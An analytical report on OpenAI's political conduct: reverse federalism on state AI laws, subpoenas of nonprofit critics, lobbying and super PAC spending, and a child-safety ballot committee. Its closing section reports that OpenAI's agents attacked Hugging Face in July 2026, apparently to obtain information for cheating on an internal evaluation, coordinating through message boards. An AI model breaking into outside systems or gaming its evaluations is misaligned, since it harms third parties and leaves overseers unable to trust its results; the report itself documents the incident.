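There is a good case for some uniformity. A regulator in a small state can learn more easily from another state's incident reports if both states use the same definitions. A developer that files one good report instead of three also has more time to investigate the incident.

Lehane overstated the agreement among states, however. He wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on the three elements, but California had removed audits from SB 53 before passing it, and Illinois added them to its own law. If Illinois legislators had strictly followed the advice against extras, they would have copied California, and audits might not have been on Lehane's list. He also left whistleblower protections off the list for states, although SB 53 contains them and he wanted them in federal law.

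If states followed the plan fully, they would create something close to a ceiling on state regulation without an act of Congress. Any state could still pass a stricter law, but OpenAI would describe it as creep, and the common standard would rise only when several states moved together. This matters most for new problems. In November 2026, for example, Newsom's agencies proposed letting California order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Officials could hardly use that power without the kind of technical judgement Lehane wanted them to leave to Washington.

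Still, reverse federalism was a real change from the letter to Newsom, because OpenAI was now urging states to pass their own binding requirements, including audits.

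## Why did OpenAI subpoena nonprofit groups that criticised it?

In the summer and autumn of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised its plan to restructure. It said it wanted to know whether they were funded by Elon Musk, who was suing the company, or by another competitor. That explains its questions about Musk's money, but not why it demanded everything one group had written about SB 53 while California's legislature was still debating the bill.

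### Musk's lawsuit and the restructuring

Musk left OpenAI in 2018, later founded xAI, and sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 over the move towards a for-profit business. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the conversion but offered an early trial, citing "the public interest at stake", Courthouse News reported. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims on 9 April, accusing Musk of trying to harm the company through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", which referred to his $97.4 billion offer in February. The judge let the counterclaims proceed in August, according to TRT World.

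Many others objected to the restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block. More than 50 California nonprofits and community groups formed a coalition against it. More than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, urged the two attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but critics thought the new plan still weakened that control.

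OpenAI was already linking these critics to Musk. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a letter of 15 May in which OpenAI's lawyers named him nearly 20 times and wrote that the company's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial gain. Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing members of the coalition to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, an OpenAI representative on a call with nonprofits suggested that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked the funders to "reveal themselves".

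### How a third-party subpoena works

A subpoena is a court-backed demand for documents or testimony. In an American federal lawsuit, either side may send one to a person or organisation outside the case (a third party) that might hold relevant evidence. Lawyers can sign it without asking a judge first. A recipient who ignores it risks punishment for contempt of court.

Federal court rules limit what the lawyers may demand. The documents must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and their value must justify the effort of producing them. The sender must also take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense. A recipient can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and then does not have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it to. It can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena.

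A 2010 appeals court ruling, *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, also lets campaign groups in California's federal courts withhold private campaign messages if disclosing them would deter people from taking part. To obtain the messages, the other side must show that they are highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere.

OpenAI's dispute with Meta followed the usual steps for a contested subpoena. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025 for evidence about Musk's bid, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI then asked the court to make Meta comply. Meta called OpenAI's request for more documents "overly burdensome", according to Fortune (2026).

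Small groups have the same rights as Meta but may not have a lawyer to help exercise them. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann said the groups would have to search their records extensively, and that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost them as much as answering. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

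### The seven groups

By October 2025, seven groups had revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates Encode's subpoenas to early August. In July, Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reported that OpenAI had already tried to subpoena the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). One request concerned AB 501, a state bill that, before legislators amended it, would have blocked OpenAI's conversion, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

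| Recipient | Date | Part in the dispute | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, and Calvin personally | Early August 2025 | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments; co-sponsored SB 53 | Nine requests, including all documents on SB 53 |
| The Midas Project, and Johnston personally | 19 August 2025 | Co-published The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report; organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures | All its funders; all documents on OpenAI's governance and structure |
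| San Francisco Foundation | By October 2025 | Asked California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets | Ties to Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta; everything on OpenAI's structure and governance |
| Ekō, a consumer campaign group | By October 2025 | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | All its funders; all documents on OpenAI's governance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | By October 2025 | Joined a legal campaign against the restructuring | The same, plus documents on SB 1047 and AB 501 |
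| Future of Life Institute, and its president, Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August, the institute on 2 October 2025 | An AI safety group critical of the restructuring | Requests its co-founder Anthony Aguirre called "quite broad" |
| CANI | By July 2025 | Supported a bill that could have hindered the restructuring | Its funding and any connection to Musk |

Of the seven groups, reporters have described only Encode as filing a brief in Musk's case. Michael Page wrote that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed one. Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee, had worked with several of the groups against the restructuring. thezvi reproduces his posts and the full list of requests to Encode.

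### The nine requests to Encode

Most of the requests to Encode concerned Musk or people OpenAI suspected of working with him:

- requests 1 and 4, on any role Musk had in founding Encode and any gift, grant or loan from him;
- requests 2 and 3, on contacts or coordination over OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg;
- request 8, on Musk's involvement in the open letter;
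- request 9, on the February 2025 offer and any other bid for OpenAI.

The other three requests went well beyond Musk. Request 5 was for documents identifying "all of ENCODE's funding sources", with the amount and date of every contribution. Request 6 covered everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance or structure and any possible change to it. In request 7, OpenAI demanded "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

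Request 7 would cover an email to a state senator about SB 53, or a text to a former OpenAI employee about the bill, even though none of the nine requests mentions legislators, students or journalists. Calvin was therefore right that OpenAI had asked for such messages. Johnston similarly said that the demand for everything the Midas Project had on the restructuring amounted in practice to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee the group had spoken to. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance could have exposed them to the company they had criticised.

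### Kwon's defence

Calvin went public on 10 October 2025, and Kwon replied for OpenAI the same day. He wrote that OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk sought to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had been among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, and Kwon thought a safety organisation siding with him "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He also said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that groups with nothing relevant could simply say so.

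Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and said third parties that join an active case should expect one. He added that a subpoena does not accuse its recipient of anything. A sheriff's deputy had served Calvin at home during dinner. Kwon said that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual process server, that deputies often do such work part-time, and that someone had called Calvin to arrange a time. Calvin told Field that the visit surprised him.

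Kwon also denied that the subpoena was about SB 53. He said OpenAI had never opposed the bill, and cited its signing of the EU Code, its testing with CAISI and UK AISI, and its staff's freedom to disagree with it in public. In a second post he defended the breadth of the demands, saying that lawyers usually begin by asking for "all" documents and then narrow the request in negotiation.

Kwon also defended subpoenaing groups that had filed nothing in the case. He said several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and OpenAI wondered who was funding them. Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. That places its founding around March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued. Kwon was therefore roughly right about the timing, but the timing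 is poor evidence that Musk funded the group.

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had given a broader reason, saying the company wanted to find out whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors "worth billions of dollars", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

### The critics' case

Calvin accepted that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and any contact with Musk. But OpenAI also sent a deputy to his home with a subpoena for private messages about a bill that would regulate the company, while legislators were still debating it. He called this intimidation. He kept quiet until Newsom signed SB 53 because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

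Page disputed Kwon's account of the law. Encode had filed as a "friend of the court", which let it argue whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest without becoming a party to the case. Nonprofits routinely file such briefs, and Page said companies very rarely subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had also filed one. Page added that Encode's brief included information about funding. Funding statements in these briefs normally say who paid for the brief and do not list every donor, so Kwon could still be right that he lacked full information about Encode's funding.

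Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon could have apologised and given that explanation, but he defended the requests as drafted.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also had doubts. He wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public and engage productively on bills like SB 53. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He compared the episode with OpenAI's earlier non-disparagement agreements, which had stopped former staff from criticising the company and which it abandoned after an outcry.

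The subpoenas also did harm beyond legal fees. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, and every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. In Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston suggests that making a group uninsurable is another way to limit its speech. OpenAI probably did not foresee how insurers would react, but a watchdog that cannot get insurance has good reason to be careful about what it publishes.

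### The groups' answers and the court's ruling

Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that Encode had refused to hand over any documents and had told OpenAI that Musk did not fund Encode, but that OpenAI had not replied. Kwon said that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that "Discovery is now closed" (discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side gathers evidence). OpenAI had gone to court when Meta objected, but it let Encode's refusal stand. Either the SB 53 files mattered little to its case, or its lawyers doubted that a judge would order Encode to produce them. Johnston also avoided giving OpenAI everything it asked for.

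In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover plans said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" the company was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery, for the time being, into the $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta and Zuckerberg had in it. The earlier remark concerned the bid, though critics have treated it as a rebuke over the nonprofits. The court did not settle what Encode or the Midas Project had to produce, but its position on the bid undercut request 9 and the questions about Meta.

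There is little evidence that Musk funded the critics. According to MEXC, Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. That connection makes OpenAI's interest in the institute easier to understand, but it does not show that Musk himself funded Encode or directed its work.

OpenAI was suspicious of CANI partly because its head, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI suspected was linked to Musk's car company. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's former name. CANI also kept its finances private, which gave OpenAI more reason to ask about them. A spokesperson told reporters that CANI's money came from various sources, including relatives of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024, and that none came from Musk, according to Tech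 Report.

OpenAI had less excuse for suspecting two of the other groups of ties to Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months before that it had no financial or other relationship with him. Ekō had told the company that it got more than 70% of its money from small online donors. Ekō had also campaigned against Musk, with a billboard in Times Square that showed him wearing a crown.

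### Which demands the lawsuit explains

OpenAI's counterclaims accused Musk of a campaign to harm it, so evidence that he had secretly paid groups to attack the company would have been relevant. Page, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, accepted that it had a legal right to such information if its requests were narrow and well founded. Requests 1, 4 and 8 meet that standard reasonably well for Encode, which had taken Musk's side in court. The questions about Meta also had some basis, because Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the bid, though Zuckerberg never joined it.

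Even these requests were less necessary than Kwon suggested, because OpenAI had more direct sources. In July 2025 a magistrate judge held Musk responsible for producing his emails from across his companies, according to Mealey's' *Musk's Business Emails Subject To Email Discovery In AI Suit* (2025). OpenAI had also subpoenaed his close associates Jared Birchall and Shivon Zilis, and in September it complained that neither had complied (MLex, 2025). That gave it some reason to seek the same evidence from the nonprofits, but asking them about Musk's money would have been enough.

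The demand for every donor is much harder to justify. OpenAI could have asked only for donors connected to Musk or xAI, as it did in request 4. O'Leary's interest in stakes held by competitors in general went beyond a lawsuit against one of them, and no general rule entitles a company to learn who pays for criticism of it.

OpenAI's demand for documents about its governance was only superficially connected to Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised and done, and the company already held its own records. It did not have its critics' strategy or the names of the people who had talked to them, and a group planning to lobby the attorneys general had good reason to keep both from OpenAI.

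The lawsuit does not explain why OpenAI demanded everything on SB 53. The bill's safety rules had no bearing on whether OpenAI had betrayed its promises to an early donor. If Musk had been behind the campaign for the bill, OpenAI could have shown it with the second half of request 7, which covered his "involvement" or coordination with Encode over SB 53. Kwon's point about standard wording does not explain the broader first half, since OpenAI's lawyers limited request 8, on the open letter, to Musk. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on both SB 53 and the lawsuit, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the subpoena was not about the bill.

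The request to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047 has the same problem, because Newsom had vetoed that bill months before Musk made his offer. AB 501 was more relevant to the lawsuit, since it would have stopped the conversion that Musk was trying to block.

None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. Litigator Ray Seilie told NBC News that the company could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day, and that asking only for documents suggested a sincere search for a link to Musk. OpenAI also pursued wealthier targets on the same theory, including Meta, which suggests it really believed there was coordination. But a sincere belief about Musk does not justify demanding a small group's correspondence on pending legislation. OpenAI could have asked one question about Musk's money and offered to pay the recipients' legal costs, which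 Grimmelmann said would have shown good faith.

### The 2026 trial

OpenAI kept looking for signs of coordination after the nonprofits had answered. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). A day later OpenAI's lawyers told the talent agency WME to preserve its communications about OpenAI and say whether it was working with Meta or other competitors (Jones, *OpenAI goes after Ari Emanuel's WME in Musk legal drama*, 2026). By then Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring OpenAI had completed in October 2025.

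OpenAI had won the trial against Musk by 22 May 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) referred to its recent victory. That victory does not vindicate the subpoenas, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's treatment of its founding mission and its donors, and OpenAI could defeat them without showing that he had paid any nonprofit. The subpoenas have had a longer effect among nonprofits. In 2026 the Chronicle of Philanthropy listed them among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company.

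## How much does OpenAI spend on politics, and who speaks for it?

OpenAI reported spending about $3.75 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Meta spends far more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes strict AI rules. That is the largest political sum linked to OpenAI, but it does not appear in the company's reports. OpenAI says the Brockmans acted as private citizens and that no outside political group speaks for the company.

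### Federal lobbying since 2023

Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter, and OpenAI's reports begin in late 2023. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, puts the company's total for 2023 to 2025 at $5.01 million. The campaign group Issue One counted just under $3 million for 2025, about 70% more than in 2024, according to Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The first two amounts in the table are estimates based on those totals. The 2026 amounts come from OpenAI's disclosures, as reported by Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

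| Period | Federal spending | Lobbyists, and bills or subjects named |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | About $0.3 million | First reports |
| 2024 | About $1.8 million | Four bills named by June |
| 2025 | Just under $3 million | Four in-house lobbyists; no bills named in the last quarter |
| January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | Four outside firms in the first quarter; AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy |
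| July to September 2026 | $1.53 million | Copyright, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, antitrust protection for companies that share information |

ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the four early bills: John Thune's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, Amy Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the CREATE AI Act on research resources, and Ted Lieu's Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act.

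OpenAI's later reports are vaguer about what it lobbied on. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026), the official filing for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI estimated its lobbying expenses at $890,000 and named Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park and Matt Rimkunas as its lobbyists. According to Legis1, Park was once general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Rimkunas worked for the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, and Oswald worked for the Democratic representative Grace Meng. OpenAI said its lobbyists had contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. It described the subjects in phrases such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright" and named no bill.

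That quarter, House Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws and Trump signed his order against them. The filing doesn't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists discussed either move or what they asked for. The law requires filers to list bill numbers as far as practicable. Anthropic did so for the third quarter of 2026, naming bills on children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

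### How OpenAI compares with its rivals

OpenAI spends less on lobbying than Google or Meta, but its spending is growing fast. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1 million, compared with $1.6 million for Anthropic, $2.9 million for Google and $7.1 million for Meta, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter OpenAI spent $1.53 million, about two-thirds more than a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $2.11 million. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), up slightly from $5.8 million a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

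The gap in staff is also large. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies in the first quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 and Meta had 86, leaving 133 for Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the government watchdog POGO, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. A company's own total normally includes those fees, so adding them may count the same money twice. This seems likelier than Infobae's explanation, which is that accounting methods caused the difference. Those methods make the companies hard to compare but cannot change the sum of three published numbers.

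### Lobbying in the states

OpenAI paid the DeVeau Burr Group $107,750 to lobby in California in 2024 and $151,250 in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. The 2024 work covered SB 1047 and AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, and the 2025 work covered SB 53. The watchdog says OpenAI opposed AB 2930, which failed. Yet Kwon had suggested bias in hiring as a suitable subject for state law in his August 2024 letter against SB 1047. A company can reasonably support state law on a subject and oppose a particular bill, but AB 2930 is the only state bill of this kind that OpenAI is known to have lobbied on that year.

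In New York, OpenAI paid Bolton-St. Johns $137,500 in 2025 for work that included the RAISE Act, and spent another $2,019 of its own. The Revolving Door Project writes that OpenAI publicly took credit for bringing that law close to California's SB 53. This helps explain Lehane's later praise for New York, since the finished act was partly what his company had asked for. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Hill that the company was "happy with the outcome" on SB 53.

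OpenAI has spent more on lobbying in Texas than in any other state, between about $0.9 million and $1.7 million since the start of 2025. That is several times its spending in California. The Texas figure is a range because lobbyists there report their pay in ranges. The amounts do not show how much of this work concerned AI rules rather than other business, such as data centres.

### What the reports leave out

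Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that federal lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which subjects it lobbied on, but not which side it took or whether it got what it wanted. The reports also leave out state lobbying, lobbying in Brussels and most advertising aimed at the public.

Lobbying filings also leave out some people. The law counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. Altman can therefore meet congressional leaders, as he did in June 2026, without counting as one. Lehane was not among the four people named in the 2025 filing, although *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) calls him OpenAI's "top lobbyist".

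Trade associations are another gap. OpenAI belongs to TechNet and is a partner of the Chamber of Progress, and both lobby against state AI bills. A member does not necessarily agree with everything its association says, but it helps fund the association's advocacy. When TechNet complained about SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI was not on the official list of opponents.

### The policy team under Chris Lehane

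Lehane's team has grown along with the budget. Curi reported three new hires for state policy in September 2026:

- Jessica Schumer, who led Amazon's public policy work in New York, took charge of the Northeast. She is a former Obama administration official and the daughter of Chuck Schumer, then leader of the Senate's Democratic minority.
- Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for Meta and for the speaker of Georgia's House, took the Southeast.
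- Thomas MacLellan, who had worked for several security companies and the National Governors Association, took state policy on cyber defence.

OpenAI also opened an office in Washington, according to a New York Times report relayed by AI Directory. The state hires fit Lehane's plan for reverse federalism and give the company connections in both parties, as its federal lobbyists already did. None of this is improper, and a larger team could answer more of legislators' questions. The team's size also gives OpenAI a regular presence that a group as small as Encode cannot match.

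### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates for Congress. A super PAC may accept unlimited money from companies and individuals and spend it on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" nonprofit. It may lobby without limit and may campaign in elections if that is not its main purpose. It generally does not have to reveal its donors. Political networks often pair a 501(c)(4) with a super PAC, using the super PAC to support candidates and the nonprofit to advertise on issues.

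OpenAI's nonprofit is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it cannot legally support candidates. In its tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, it answered "No" to a question about campaigning. It answered "Yes" to a question about whether it had lobbied or chosen a tax option that sets limits on lobbying, so the answer does not prove that it lobbied.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). It raised more than $125 million that year and started 2026 with over $70 million in the bank, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, which holds a stake in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. The Brockmans gave $25 million, nearly three times what OpenAI has reported spending on federal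 lobbying since 2023.

Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) cites a September New York Times report that the couple backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Neither Leading the Future nor Brockman's spokesperson would comment, so the reason is unknown. The Decoder reported that Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025. The two gifts add up to the $50 million that post-election coverage attributed to the couple.

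Leading the Future, a super PAC, says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework" and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It supports candidates of both parties who prefer a federal law to differing state laws. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has run social media advertisements asking Congress for a national standard to replace state rules. The public can see who gave to the super PAC, but not necessarily who paid for those advertisements.

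The network spent millions on at least 48 House and Senate races. In May 2026 it promised money to Jay Obernolte for his 2 June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Two days after the primary, Obernolte released the draft federal AI bill that Lehane later praised. The network also set out to keep Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, out of Congress.

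| Candidate | Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat | New York House primary | Pledged millions against him | Lost |
| Melissa Bean, Democrat | Illinois House primary | Over $1 million for her | Won the primary |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida House seat | Over $300,000 for him, in the primary | Won |
| Julia Letlow, Republican | Louisiana Senate seat | Part of $2 million for three Senate races | Won narrowly |
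| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina Senate seat | Over $2 million for her | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | North Carolina House seat | Over $500,000 for her | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana House seat | Over $500,000 for him | Lost |

According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, put $4.8 million into Graham's race. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

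Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reported that dozens of the network's candidates won but that most of those in competitive races lost. The network spent most of its money on people already expected to win, so its many winners are weak evidence of its power over voters. Its losses are only slightly better evidence, since Republicans lost almost everywhere that night. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the network aimed to scare legislators out of taking up AI safety. If so, the defeat of Bores in a primary may matter more than any result in November, because other state legislators who write AI bills also hope to reach Congress.

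### The statement of 1 June 2026

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded PAC, and would be open about any change. It said employees could donate or advise campaigns in a personal capacity. The Brockmans had supported Leading the Future (LTF) in that capacity, it said, and OpenAI "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". It also said that groups advocating on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and should not use astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement.

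Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because of public opinion but "stood up a super PAC" to oppose candidates who support it. The argument is especially strong in the case of Brockman, who signed the White House Accord on the company's behalf in September. Legislators who have seen him represent OpenAI can hardly be expected to forget that when his money is spent in their primaries. He also presumably shares the company's financial interest in the rules, which matters more as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public.

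OpenAI can reasonably answer that executives keep the right to make political donations, and that a company vetting its staff's giving would be exercising more political control. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future's conduct also differs from OpenAI's stated policy. The network campaigned against Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which Lehane held up in July as a model for other states. A company that controlled the network and meant what Lehane wrote would not have campaigned against Bores. The difference is therefore some evidence that OpenAI does not direct the network, but it could also mean that OpenAI's praise for state laws is insincere.

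OpenAI could benefit from Leading the Future without having any say in it, so the company's June statement doesn't answer the critics' best argument. The two want the same thing on preemption, and a legislator who fears the network has reason to be more accommodating to OpenAI's lobbyists. OpenAI could weaken this suspicion by publicly criticising the campaign against Bores. In its June statement, it said Leading the Future does not speak for the company but did not criticise anything the network had done.

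Internal records could show whether OpenAI shaped the network. The useful ones would be messages between Lehane's staff and the network's strategists about candidates, polling or advertisements, and any sign that Brockman discussed his gifts with the company's policy staff. If the pledge was withdrawn after pressure from colleagues, that would also show that the company and its president were less separate than OpenAI said. Federal election records identify donors but do not include such conversations. The ban on coordination covers candidates, not donors or their employers, so election regulators would have little reason to look for them. A congressional committee could subpoena the records, and several Democrats have promised investigations of technology companies in the new Congress. If the records showed no contact, OpenAI's account would be hard to dispute.

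Altman also donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Tools for Humanity, a company he co-founded and chairs, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., according to the Revolving Door Project. The June statement doesn't cover those gifts because it applies only to OpenAI's own money.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In California, OpenAI spent its own money on politics. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming them. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had lobbied against it. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, responded with a ballot initiative, a proposed law that voters decide on directly. OpenAI filed a rival initiative, and the two then agreed on a compromise, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI founded and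 funded a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, to win support for it.

State records confirm OpenAI's link to the committee. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which its lawyer Ann O'Leary signed on 22 January, gives the committee's official name as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. Anyone who looked up the committee would have seen OpenAI's name. California counts an organisation as a sponsor if it supplies at least 80% of a committee's money or plays a large part in running it.

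Critics have accused the "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition" of astroturfing. A parents' group that received an invitation from the coalition might not have checked the state filing. That form lists the owners of OpenAI's operating company, not the organisations that joined the coalition, so it cannot show what those organisations knew, but the invitations could. The accusation would largely fail if the invitations identified OpenAI as the funder. If they didn't, an accurate name in a state database would be a poor defence, because the standard OpenAI set in June was honesty about whom a group represents, which takes more than following the filing rules.

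OpenAI did not mention the coalition in its June statement. It wrote that many technology companies fund PACs to shape the public debate about AI and that "OpenAI has not", and it denied donating to "political candidates or campaigns". That denial was misleading at best. Although a ballot committee is not a super PAC and this one supported no candidate, promoting a ballot initiative is campaigning in the ordinary sense of the word, and most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had put no money into a campaign.

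O'Leary had earlier defended OpenAI's subpoenas of its critics by saying the company wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in competitors. The groups the coalition approached had at least as good a reason to ask who was behind it. OpenAI could have told them in the invitation.

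## Why did OpenAI ask for mandatory rules in 2026?

OpenAI says it wants mandatory rules because AI has become much more capable in a short time, which is probably part of the reason. But the company had already asked Congress for binding rules in June 2026, when California and New York had passed safety laws and Illinois was about to. Its agents attacked Hugging Face a month later. In response, OpenAI also asked from August for the law to make developers monitor their models during training and warn any organisation those models broke into.

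### Who knew about the incidents, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

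After that, OpenAI was fairly open. It went public before the end of July and, according to Commission officials, told the European Commission first. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that California law required none of this. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's staff described the agents' behaviour, including how they had worked together through message boards. On 26 August OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack.

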